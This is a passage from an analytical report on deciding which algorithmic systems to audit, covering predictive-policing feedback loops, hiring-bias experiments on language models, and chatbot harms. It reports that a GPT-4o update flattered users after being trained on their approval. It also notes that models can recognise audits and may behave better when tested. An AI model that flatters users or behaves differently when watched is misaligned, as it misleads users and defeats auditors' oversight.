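O'Neil uses "feedback" in two nearly opposite senses. With corrective feedback, the modeller learns about the model's errors and uses them to improve it. Google gets plenty of this feedback because it can change the colour of the type in an advertisement, show each version to ten million people and count the clicks. In a self-confirming loop, a system's output helps produce the facts that seem to prove it right. Washington's school district, for example, never found out whether the 206 teachers it dismissed were bad at their jobs, but the dismissals looked like a success because the district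 now had 206 fewer teachers rated bad.

New data doesn't necessarily correct a system's mistakes. Software that directs police patrols may receive new crime records every day, but if the patrols determine which crimes get recorded, those records may only repeat the software's earlier mistakes.

### Is this a fourth test?

O'Neil argues that a high reoffending score can lead to a longer sentence and so to more reoffending, and she calls this feedback loop "a signature quality of a WMD". But she leaves feedback loops out when she sums up her three tests. She treats them as part of the damage test, and in her Introduction she claims only that "most" WMDs create them.

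Requiring a feedback loop would make a poor fourth test. The health-care software used a poor proxy for illness and Robodebt used bad arithmetic. Both did harm without a loop, so both would escape an audit if a loop were required. A loop can also be harmless, as when a music service recommends a song because many people played it, and the recommendation leads more people to play it.

A feedback loop matters to a screener mainly because it makes a system look better than it is. Checking for one helps the screener decide how far to trust the deployer's evidence.

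### Two districts and an urn

Researchers have studied these loops most closely in predictive policing, the use of past crime data to decide where to send officers. PredPol, one of the best-known products, divides a city into squares 500 feet on a side and estimates the crime rate in each. Its model, which comes from earthquake research, gives every square a steady background rate and raises the estimate for a while after each crime, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The software uses only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, so unrecorded crimes don't affect its estimates.

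Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the process to a simple model with one officer and two districts:

1. An urn holds one ball for every crime on record, red for district A and black for district B.
2. Each morning the police draw a ball, send the officer to the matching district, and put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.
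4. Nobody records anything in the other district that day.

Suppose the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime on a visit to either district. The record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer spends about 600 days in A and finds about 60 crimes, and spends the other 400 or so in B and finds about 40. The record is then roughly 120 to 80. The police have twice as much data, and A still appears to have 50 percent more crime than B. If they had chosen the district by coin toss each day, the officer would have found about 50 crimes in each, and the record would have begun to even out.

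Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of the patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve whose shape here depends only on the starting record. The police therefore never learn that the districts are the same. If the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, A's share typically ends within about five points of 60 percent. If it starts with only six and four, early luck matters more, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

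Now suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. B should get about 52 percent of the patrols, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually gets all of them, even if A starts with 60 of the 100 recorded crimes. On the first day, the chance of a new record is 6 percent for A (0.6 × 10 percent) and 4.4 percent for B (0.4 × 11 percent). B therefore supplies about 42 percent of new records but has only 40 percent of the old ones. Its share of all records slowly rises, which brings it more patrols and still more records.

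With these numbers, the two districts would draw level only after about 7,000 recorded crimes, which would take one officer more than 170 years. The drift is faster if the districts differ more or if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, and let old records gradually drop out. The busiest district had about 31 percent more crime than the next, so it should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

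Residents can also report crimes when no officer is nearby, so adding their reports weakens the loop, though it doesn't remove it. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives Oakland's busiest district about 60 percent of the patrols, only three points too many. But that result depends on residents of both districts being equally likely to report a crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues that used simulated crime in Bogotá. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, regardless of how much crime there was.

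Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90 percent of patrols go to a district, the police discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. In the example with 60 and 40 recorded crimes and equal crime rates, the daily chance of adding a record becomes 2.4 percent for A (0.6 × 10 percent × 0.4) and 2.4 percent for B (0.4 × 10 percent × 0.6). If B's crime rate is 11 percent, its chance becomes 2.64 percent, so the new records match the 10 to 11 ratio of the crime rates.

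A city can filter its data this way before entering it, without seeing the vendor's code, but it needs a log of where its officers went. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected patrols fluctuated around the right share. The correction assumes that a visit reveals crime at the true rate in both districts, so it may fail if officers search harder in one than in the other.

### Oakland and Los Angeles

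The Oakland data came from Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared police records with an independent estimate of drug use, based on a national health survey and a simulated population of the city. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely poor, non-white areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

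That result shows bias passing from the records into the patrols, but not a loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the records. The algorithm's estimates for targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime, but the 20 percent was an assumption.

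Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that drug crime was a useful example because the health survey provided a check on the police records. She added that any reasonable model trained on those records would have made similar predictions. Both replies are fair, but police have to discover most drug possession themselves, whereas a burglary victim usually calls them, so a feedback loop is likely to be stronger for drugs. The Markup (2021) also points out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions. The companies had not released their raw data, so independent researchers had few alternatives.

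A field trial in Los Angeles did use real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received daily maps with 20 small boxes to visit in their spare time on shift. Each day the police chose at random between a map drawn by an algorithm and one drawn by a human analyst, and the officers didn't know which they had. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. The p-value was 0.70, so differences at least this large would occur 70 percent of the time if the choice of map had no effect.

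Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes. More crime also occurred in the algorithm's boxes than in the analysts', and arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' boxes in two divisions and lower in the third. Brantingham and Mohler disclosed that they co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

The trial doesn't refute the Oakland simulation. It covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if predictions focus on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion. They also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have relied on the same skewed records. If both sent officers to the wrong places, the racial make-up of arrests could be the same on days when the algorithm directed patrols and days when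 analysts did, and still be unfair.

The trial also could provide little evidence about a feedback loop that grows over months, because the two kinds of map alternated at random within each division, and crimes recorded on either kind of day presumably entered the same database. Semsar and colleagues also note that the trial did not examine where police ended up after long use of the software.

### When patrols change the record

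A feedback loop depends on police presence changing what gets recorded in a place. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured this effect in a US jurisdiction of more than one million people. On November 20, 2019, the police added home and business burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used to choose which boxes officers should patrol. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list of crimes, but officers no longer received them. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes that they never saw.

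Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, nearly 30 percent of the average. But reports of gunfire rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, about equal to the average of 0.49. Officers may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to report them with police nearby. Because PredPol counted these reports, patrols raised its crime estimates, which favored sending more patrols. Deterring serious crime had the opposite effect, because fewer recorded crimes lowered the estimates. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the algorithm uses.

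The racial effects were less reassuring than those in Los Angeles. Patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime without a proportional reduction for Black people, and there was weaker evidence that they increased traffic arrests of Black people. Both results can be right, because Jabri measured the effect of sending police to a box at all, while the Los Angeles trial measured the effect of replacing an analyst with an algorithm.

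An alternative to PredPol is ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime has been densest. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in a 300-day simulation based on Baltimore crime records, and both produced feedback loops. PredPol divided officers more evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings and detected the most crime in seven. But they concluded that PredPol amplified bias faster and might therefore do worse over a longer period. By one of their measures, though, a hot-spot method that used only the last month's records usually drifted fastest.

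In some settings, the drift sent more police to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. Residents in the simulation reported 40 percent of crimes everywhere, so it did not include the uneven reporting in the Bogotá study. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume which group a loop will hurt, and not to exempt a police force from an audit because it uses a simple crime map.

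### People who never get a chance

The outcome is missing for the unpatrolled district, as it is for rejected applicants, whose work the employer never sees. A parole board has the same problem, since it learns whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and a model recommends 200. The employer hires all 200, and 160 do well, so the vendor advertises a success rate of 80 percent. That figure would be the same however many of the 800 rejected applicants would have done well. If only 80 of them would have, the model is very good at choosing people. If 640 would have, the model is no better than hiring at random, which would also have produced a success rate of 80 percent.

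Retraining the model on the employer's recruits doesn't solve this. If the model rejects everyone who has taken a career break, none of these people will be among the recruits, so the new data can't show that they would have been good at the job. As with credit checks in hiring, the employer may keep believing in the rule only because it never tests it.

Deployers can recover some of the missing outcomes. An employer could hire a few people at random from just below the pass mark, and a lender may be able to see how rejected applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Washington's school district could have asked Sarah Wysocki's new school in Virginia how she was doing. A parole board can't release dangerous prisoners as an experiment, but if some of its members are more lenient than others, it can study the people whom the lenient members released and the stricter ones would have kept in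 prison. These methods cost money, and a random hire may do badly, so few deployers are likely to use them unless somebody asks them to.

### Predictions that change the outcome

An employer's prediction about a rejected applicant doesn't change how good they would have been at the job, even if the employer never finds out. Some predictions, however, change the outcome they predict. Computer scientists call the formal study of models that do this performative prediction. It differs from ordinary statistics in that the data depend on which model people use. A model is "stable" if it fits the data produced by its own use better than any other model would, so retraining it on those data changes nothing.

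A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose certain defendants have a 40 percent chance of reoffending after a short sentence and a 50 percent chance after a long one, and judges give long sentences to anyone with a predicted risk above 45 percent. If a model predicts 50 percent, the defendants get long sentences and half of them reoffend. If it predicts 40 percent, they get short sentences and 40 percent reoffend. Both models are accurate, so a court that used only the first would find no error to correct, even though the second leads to less crime and less time in prison.

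A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. If a model correctly warns of a burglary and the patrol sent in response scares off the burglar, the warning looks like a false alarm. Accuracy rates alone therefore cannot prove that a model is bad or that it does no harm.

### Three questions for the screener

**Does the output change the data by which the deployer judges the system?** The screener should ask who records the results and whether the system's output affects what they do or see. For example, a burglary victim files a report without having seen the patrol map, but an officer who finds drugs may be in that area because of the map. The answer is also yes when people use a system's output to evaluate the system, as when researchers used Washington's teacher ratings to measure whether the ratings had improved teaching.

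**Does the deployer see outcomes for the people it refused?** The deployer should state how many people it refused last year and how many of those people it has outcomes for. The second number will often be zero, which isn't misconduct, but any accuracy figure then covers only the people the system accepted.

**Does anyone act on errors?** The deployer should describe a recent error, who noticed it and what changed as a result. Houston's school district would have failed this question, because it did not promptly correct known mistakes in teachers' scores. The screener also needs to know what the deployer counts as an error. O'Neil writes that for the people running many commercial WMDs, "Their feedback is money". A company that finds customers for payday loans may take rising revenue as proof that its model works, even if the borrowers are worse off. Users' approval can be similarly misleading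 when a chatbot is trained on it.

If the system's output changes the data, or if the deployer can't see what happened to the people the system refused, the screener should set the accuracy figures aside and base the audit decision on the stakes. If nobody acts on errors either, a fault is likely to last, which is a reason to audit a high-stakes system sooner.

Good answers to the questions about feedback shouldn't exempt a system from an audit. FICO gets corrective feedback from lenders, but that feedback did not help a Mississippi woman whose credit file wrongly listed a debt.

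A system with a feedback loop also needs a repeat audit, because the fault may develop only after the first one. In one of the Baltimore simulations, police were spread more evenly across neighbourhoods on day 1 than on day 300.

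## Applying the tests to large language models

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on vast amounts of text, and it answers in free text, so people can use it for almost any task that involves words. O'Neil devised her tests for models that mostly do one job each, whereas the same LLM can rank job applicants for an employer and keep a lonely teenager company.

Two of the tests barely help to sort the uses of a popular LLM. One is opacity. A person using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, knows that she is talking to a chatbot, while a job applicant may not know that a recruiter pasted her résumé into it, but neither can see how it reached its answer. O'Neil told the US Senate forum in 2023 that "nobody (including the inventors!) can account for each word" of an LLM's response.

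LLMs are more open to outside testing than COMPAS. Researchers needed public records requests to study COMPAS, but anyone with an account can send an LLM thousands of invented résumés. Outsiders still can't see the instructions a particular employer gave the LLM or its responses to other users.

Large language models also easily meet the scale test. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Even a minor use relies on the same model as all the others, and O'Neil's test also covers models that could grow. By her wording, an official who uses ChatGPT to fix the commas in a memo is using a system that is both opaque and large. Only the damage test can distinguish this use from that of a colleague who uses ChatGPT to decide who gets a benefit.

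### Why the failures are hard to read

An LLM has none of the features that make a credit score fairly easy to check. A credit score's formula has a fixed list of inputs and produces one number, the lender compares that number with a cut-off, and the same credit file gives the same result tomorrow.

Any detail in the text given to an LLM can act as an input, including details nobody meant it to use. The 2026 paper *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews earlier research on LLMs' decisions. In one study, models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. In another, nine models could infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of their résumés, even after researchers had removed identifying details. An employer who deletes names from résumés therefore may not have hidden applicants' race from the LLM.

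The output has no fixed form either. An employer can ask for a yes or no, a mark out of 100, a ranking or a summary. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) looks at summaries, using invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, with 320 first names drawn from eight combinations of race and gender. If the recruiter reads only the summary, an unflattering one can lose an applicant the interview, even though a deployer might tell a screener that a summarizing tool doesn't judge anyone.

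Answers can also change from one run to the next, because developers usually set LLMs to pick words partly at random. Suppose a borderline résumé gets a yes in 70 percent of runs. Two applicants with that same résumé would then get different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An auditor who ran each résumé only once could mistake such a difference for discrimination.

An LLM will readily give reasons for a decision, but they may not be the real ones, so the decision may still be opaque. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small, freely available models a quiz question and several possible answers, each with a short profile. After a model had chosen, Rastogi asked which option it had ruled out and what that option's profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the replies that named a specific missing fact, the profile actually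 contained that fact.

Rastogi then took cases in which the fact really was missing and added it. In one set of tests, adding the fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence, but two other sets did not confirm this. The candidates were films and people in a quiz, not job applicants, and larger models may give better explanations of their choices. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to accept a rejection letter written by an LLM as proof that a system is open. A deployer could be asked to correct the stated fault, run the case again and see whether the result changes, as Rastogi did.

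Finally, developers often replace old versions of a model, sometimes without changing the product's name, so an audit may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Experiments on hiring show how much can change between versions.

### The same résumé under two names

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 LLMs released between 2023 and 2026. For each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, they invented four pairs of candidates, with one candidate in each pair given a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The LLM was told to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering a phone interview.

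The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters found a smaller gap, 1.6 points, among human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results could easily be chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

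The results for gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make newer models behave acceptably reversed the bias, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. OpenAI's models went from favouring white names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024, and a 2026 model showed no clear gap on race or gender. An employer who audited the 2023 model would therefore have learned very little about bias in the 2026 model.

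The average gap also does not show how often a name changed the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo treated both candidates alike in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510 pairs produces the gap of 2.12 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. Its gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names implies that it favoured the Black name in about 2,180 pairs and the white name in about 1,460. So although it favoured Black names on average, it turned down many Black candidates while accepting the matching white ones. A model with no average gap could treat individuals just as arbitrarily.

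The experiment used one fixed set of instructions and required a one-word answer, and the results may depend heavily on both. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the names, to check an earlier result on charitable aid. In the earlier work, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side.

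Vohra and Ravikiran found a rating advantage about half as large as the earlier one. They could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study for hiring, but not for lending or triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, according to the 2026 paper on pain management. The advantage a candidate got from being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured.

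They also found that the models nearly always recognised an audit when its purpose was obvious. When two applications differed only in the applicant's race or a hobby, the models declared a tie. Real applicants don't come in identical pairs, so good behaviour on this test is weak evidence of what happens when an employer compares two people with different careers.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) likewise found no overall effect of names on scores, but names may still affect scores for some combinations of model and job. Detailed numerical scores reflected changes in qualifications more reliably than yes-or-no decisions did, though the scores needed calibrating first. The paper recommends checking the model and the decision rule together for the specific job.

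Not all the research agrees. Among the earlier studies reviewed in the paper on pain management, one found that LLMs gave worse advice to people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and that Black women fared worst across 42 versions of the prompt. Another found that hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, though this depended on the prompt. A third, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, found that white women's names did best.

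Studies of gender more often find that LLMs favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites an evaluation of 22 LLMs across 70 professions in which nearly all the models favoured women. It also discusses a contrary finding, which may be due to how researchers framed the task and to gendered language in job descriptions. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less. An employer who tested only the hiring decision would miss the difference in pay.

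Other résumé details besides names are worth varying. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) changed gender, race and education in résumés that 12 LLMs matched to 40 job descriptions. The paper raises the concern that candidates from prestigious institutions get preferential treatment. That preference is harder to judge than a preference for a name, because an employer may regard a degree as a real qualification. O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, would compare equally qualified applicants, but somebody first has to decide which qualifications are legitimate for the job.

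A screener can't tell from this research which group a particular hiring tool will favour, but doesn't need to know that to decide whether the tool must be audited. The applicant could miss out on a job and usually can't appeal, so the stakes are high on the scale used for other systems. The experiments are more useful for planning the audit, which should test the employer's version of the model, with its actual instructions and answer format, for the job in question.

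Auditors can test large samples by inventing pairs of applications. If names change the answer in 5.8 percent of pairs, as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo, an auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 2.12 points, and about 18,000 for the same chance of detecting a gap of half a point. Few employers get that many applications for a job. Finding no gap in a test of 100 pairs is very weak evidence that none exists.

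### Conversations about suicide

Unlike hiring, an open conversation with a language model may involve no decision about a person, no refusal and no form, and any harm depends on what the user does next.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

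These numbers measure how many people in danger use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Any population this large includes many suicidal people, and some of them may have received good advice. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimate considerably because such conversations are rare. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up about 800,000 of the 1.2 million.

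The more important figure is how often the chatbot responds badly. OpenAI reported that an updated version of its GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91 percent of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The company had chosen hard cases, so the 9 percent failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. But even if only one in 100 of the 1.2 million people received a dangerous answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

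The best-known lawsuit over such answers is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that ChatGPT, which he first used for schoolwork, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since ChatGPT could have repeatedly directed him to seek help and still given him dangerous replies.

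Many more people have sued since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed against OpenAI on two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, especially for children. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four of the others. They had already filed a dozen in California's state courts, which have combined many of those into one coordinated proceeding.

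Tech Justice Law (2026) reports that one of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The alleged harms also go beyond suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive.

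These are allegations, and even a well-founded one may be hard to prove. O'Neil told the Super Data Science Podcast that technology companies often reply that the person would probably have come to harm anyway. She therefore looks for patterns across a group of users, which requires data that the companies hold. Her nonprofit, OCEAN, works with a lawyer for parents whose children killed themselves after talking to chatbots, so she is not a neutral observer. Before she had the data, she also predicted that it would not support the idea that chatbots help with young people's anxiety.

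A screener doesn't have to wait for the courts, because the worst plausible result of a wrong answer to a suicidal teenager is death.

O'Neil ranks chatbots that encourage suicide among the worst systems, although people can choose not to use ChatGPT. A lonely child may come to depend on it, which makes it harder to stop, but that is different from having no choice, as when a job applicant must take an employer's test. Lack of choice is a good reason to audit a system sooner, but a system shouldn't be exempt because people can refuse it.

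### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's explanation describes a self-confirming loop. Developers train a chatbot partly by rewarding replies that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened another that had limited flattery.

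OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the good results. In effect, it had trained the model to win approval and then taken approval as evidence that the model was good. Public complaints ended this feedback loop within days because the flattery was so obvious, but a subtler fault could have lasted much longer.

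According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general cite the flattery and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. A court may need to decide whether the flattery was a mistake or a deliberate way to increase engagement, but a screener doesn't, because satisfied users are poor evidence that a chatbot is safe in either case.

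The episode also shows that a single audit cannot establish how a model will behave after an update. An auditor who approved GPT-4o on April 24 would have approved a version that OpenAI replaced the next day.

### Answers about voting

Factual questions are easier to check because they have right answers. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. It took its questions from popular Google searches and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Some mistakes were harmless, but 5.9 percent of the answers could have led a voter to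 miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The failure rate depends heavily on how failure is defined. A different study, described in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026), found that nearly a third of answers about voting were faulty, but it counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones.

Accuracy varied more between services than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about voting rules one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In Spanish, 32 percent of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal can't mislead anyone about when to vote, so a test that counted only false statements would miss this difference, even though it leaves Spanish speakers with less help.

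If a million people asked questions like those in the sample, about 59,000 would get an answer that could mislead them. This estimate is rough, because people who chat at length may get better or worse answers than people who type a short search. Losing a vote harms a person much less than losing a job does, but nobody can restore the vote after the election. A screener who treats a lost vote as a serious loss would therefore have to rate the stakes as high.

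### Auditing one use at a time

The article by O'Neil's firm in MIT Sloan Management Review recommends auditing LLMs one use at a time, starting with the uses where the stakes are highest. It gives this advice because LLMs are hard to audit more because they have so many uses than because they are technically complex. A city might start with the LLM uses on its own website. The article cites a New York City government chatbot that wrongly told people that landlords could refuse tenants on rental assistance and that employers could take a cut of workers' tips.

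Its main example is Tessa, a chatbot that the company X2AI built for the National Eating Disorders Association. Nearly 70,000 people used the association's human-staffed helpline in 2022. The association closed the helpline in May 2023 and intended Tessa to replace it, so people who wanted the association's help could no longer choose to talk to its helpline staff. Tessa then gave some users harmful diet advice, such as keeping a "safe daily calorie deficit", and the association took the chatbot down the same month.

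ORCAA would have begun by asking who could get hurt. Diet advice that is unhelpful to most visitors can cause a relapse in someone with an eating disorder, so the audit would have considered these users separately. Testers would then have tried to trick Tessa into giving toxic advice, and the association would have regularly checked its answers against a list of correct ones. According to the article, such an audit could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, though it is easy to design the right test after seeing screenshots of the failure.

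Tessa had one purpose and a fairly clear group of users. ChatGPT has neither, and this is the best argument for auditing the model itself. Its users move from one subject to another. Adam Raine reportedly started by using it for schoolwork, and an audit of ChatGPT as a homework helper might never have included a conversation about suicide.

Auditing the model can also avoid repeated work. If a thousand organisations build products on a model that flatters people, a thousand separate audits might find the same fault, but only the developer could retrain the model. The developer may also hold records of millions of conversations, while a deployer sees only its own. The chatbots in the voting test had very different error rates for the same use, so the choice of model or product matters.

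An audit of a language model can't show that a particular employer uses it fairly. Vohra and Ravikiran's results depended on the form of the question, and *Can AI Judge You?* found that a model may have a problem with one job and not another. The questions and answers in a general test may have been in the model's training data, and testers can't look for dangers that none of them has imagined. A model may also behave better for the auditor than for the public if it detects signs that it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

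O'Neil is therefore right about systems that judge people, where the deployer's instructions and the way staff use the answers can determine who gets hurt. For open conversation, it makes more sense to treat the whole public chatbot as one use and audit the company that runs it. OpenAI, for example, both develops and deploys ChatGPT. A city probably can't order that audit, so a state or national regulator would have to order it, but the city can still screen how its own departments use the model.

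| Use of the same LLM | Worst plausible result | Stakes | What to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the grammar of a memo | An awkward sentence | Low | Nothing |
| Summarising complaints against people on benefits | Someone loses a benefit because the summary left out her side | High, if staff rely on the summary and an appeal comes too late | The department's use, including what staff read before deciding |
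| Ranking job applicants | A qualified person never gets an interview | High | The employer's version, instructions and answer format |
| Open conversation with the public | A user in distress dies | High | The public product and the model behind it |

A department that uses a language model to correct memos can gradually start using it to summarise complaints without buying anything new, so its form should include a question about what staff do with the model's answers.

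The form should record the model's version and whether people use it through the developer's app or its API, since the two can have different safeguards. When the version changes, a deployer with a high-stakes use should rerun a fixed set of test cases and send the results to the screener. For a hiring tool, these could be the 1,000 pairs of résumés from the auditor's first test, plus a few hundred new pairs in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

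## Combining the answers and counting the errors

A screener has to turn three answers, on opacity, scale and damage, into one decision about whether to audit a system. O'Neil doesn't give a rule for combining them. Her definition suggests that a system should meet all three tests to be audited, yet some of her own examples barely meet one of them. With the same answers, one rule can send more than ten times as many systems to audit as another.

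### Five rules

A city could choose any of these:

- **All three.** Audit a system only if it is opaque, large and damaging.
- **Two of three.** Audit it if it meets any two tests.
- **Any one.** Audit it if it meets a single test.
- **Weighted score.** Give points for each test and audit every system above a pass mark.
- **Stakes first.** Put every high-stakes system on the audit list, and use opacity and scale only to decide which goes first.

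A weighted score lets a high mark on one test make up for a low mark on another. Suppose a screener marks each test out of ten. A spam filter might get 9 for opacity, 10 for scale and 1 for damage, a total of 20. Washington's teacher scores might get 9, 2 and 7, a total of 18, so the city would audit the spam filter first. Counting damage twice would put the teacher scores first, 25 to 21. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a deployer who dislikes the result can argue for different ones.

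A rule can also include an override. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is not classed as high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people cannot use this exemption.

### A thousand invented systems

In this invented example, a city has 1,000 systems, of which 50 are harmful and need an audit. The answer to each test is yes for 90 percent of the harmful systems and no for 70 percent of the harmless ones. The tests are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.

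The probability that a harmful system gets three yeses is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so requiring all three catches about 36 of the 50. For a harmless system the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, which produces about 26 false alarms among the other 950. The table gives the same calculation for the other rules. The weighted score gives two points for damage and one each for opacity and scale, with a pass mark of three, so it flags damaging systems that are also opaque or large.

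| Rule | Harmful systems caught | False alarms | Total audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 36 | 26 | 62 |
| Weighted score | 45 | 145 | 190 |
| Two of three | 49 | 205 | 254 |
| Stakes first | 45 | 285 | 330 |
| Any one | 50 | 624 | 674 |

Auditing systems that meet at least two of the three tests, instead of all three, catches 12 more harmful systems and adds about 180 needless audits, or 15 for each extra harmful system. That may be worthwhile if the extra system is another Robodebt. Auditing systems that meet even one test catches only about one more harmful system and adds more than 400 further needless audits.

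In this table, stakes first makes more errors of both kinds than two of three, because it relies on the damage test alone, while under two of three, two correct tests can override a mistaken one. However, the table leaves out the order of the audits. If the city starts with the high-stakes systems that are also both opaque and large, its first 62 audits find 36 harmful systems, the same as under the all-three rule. The next 128, on systems that met one of the other two tests, find about 8. The last 140 find less than one. The city can stop when the money runs out, and the systems it hasn't reached stay on the list instead of being declared safe.

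A city that can afford five audits a year would need about 12 years to complete even 62, so the order of the list matters more to it than the length.

The results also depend on the guess that 50 systems are harmful, and no city knows its true figure before it starts. If only 10 were harmful, the two-of-three rule would still produce about 214 false alarms, and the share of audits that found harm would fall from 19 percent to 4 percent.

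### When the tests overlap

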